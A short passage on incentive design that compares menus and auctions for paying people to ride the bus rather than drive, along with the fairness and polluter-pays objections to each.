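Another way to avoid the charge of unequal treatment is to use a menu, which gives everyone the same options. The planner needs no personal traits to set these options, so its offers cannot discriminate by proxy. In the earlier example, A and C both happened to receive €1.50 for each day on the bus, but only A gained overall, so the menu rewarded the more willing person. For a simple choice between bus and car, a menu reduces to one payment for everyone, which satisfies the demand for equal pay but is no longer personalised.

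Some auctions pay every winner the same price, so A and C get equal pay and A keeps more of the gain. Others pay winners their own bids, so they can get different sums for the same bus ride. Letting people name their own price may satisfy those who object to a planner guessing what they are worth. It does not help someone who bids low because they are poor, and the 64% who objected to hiring the cheapest applicant might object to this too.

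None of these designs satisfies the polluter-pays principle, because they all use other people's money to persuade drivers to stop doing harm. F's position improves only if the planner lets F join on the same terms and pays for a bus ride F would have taken anyway.
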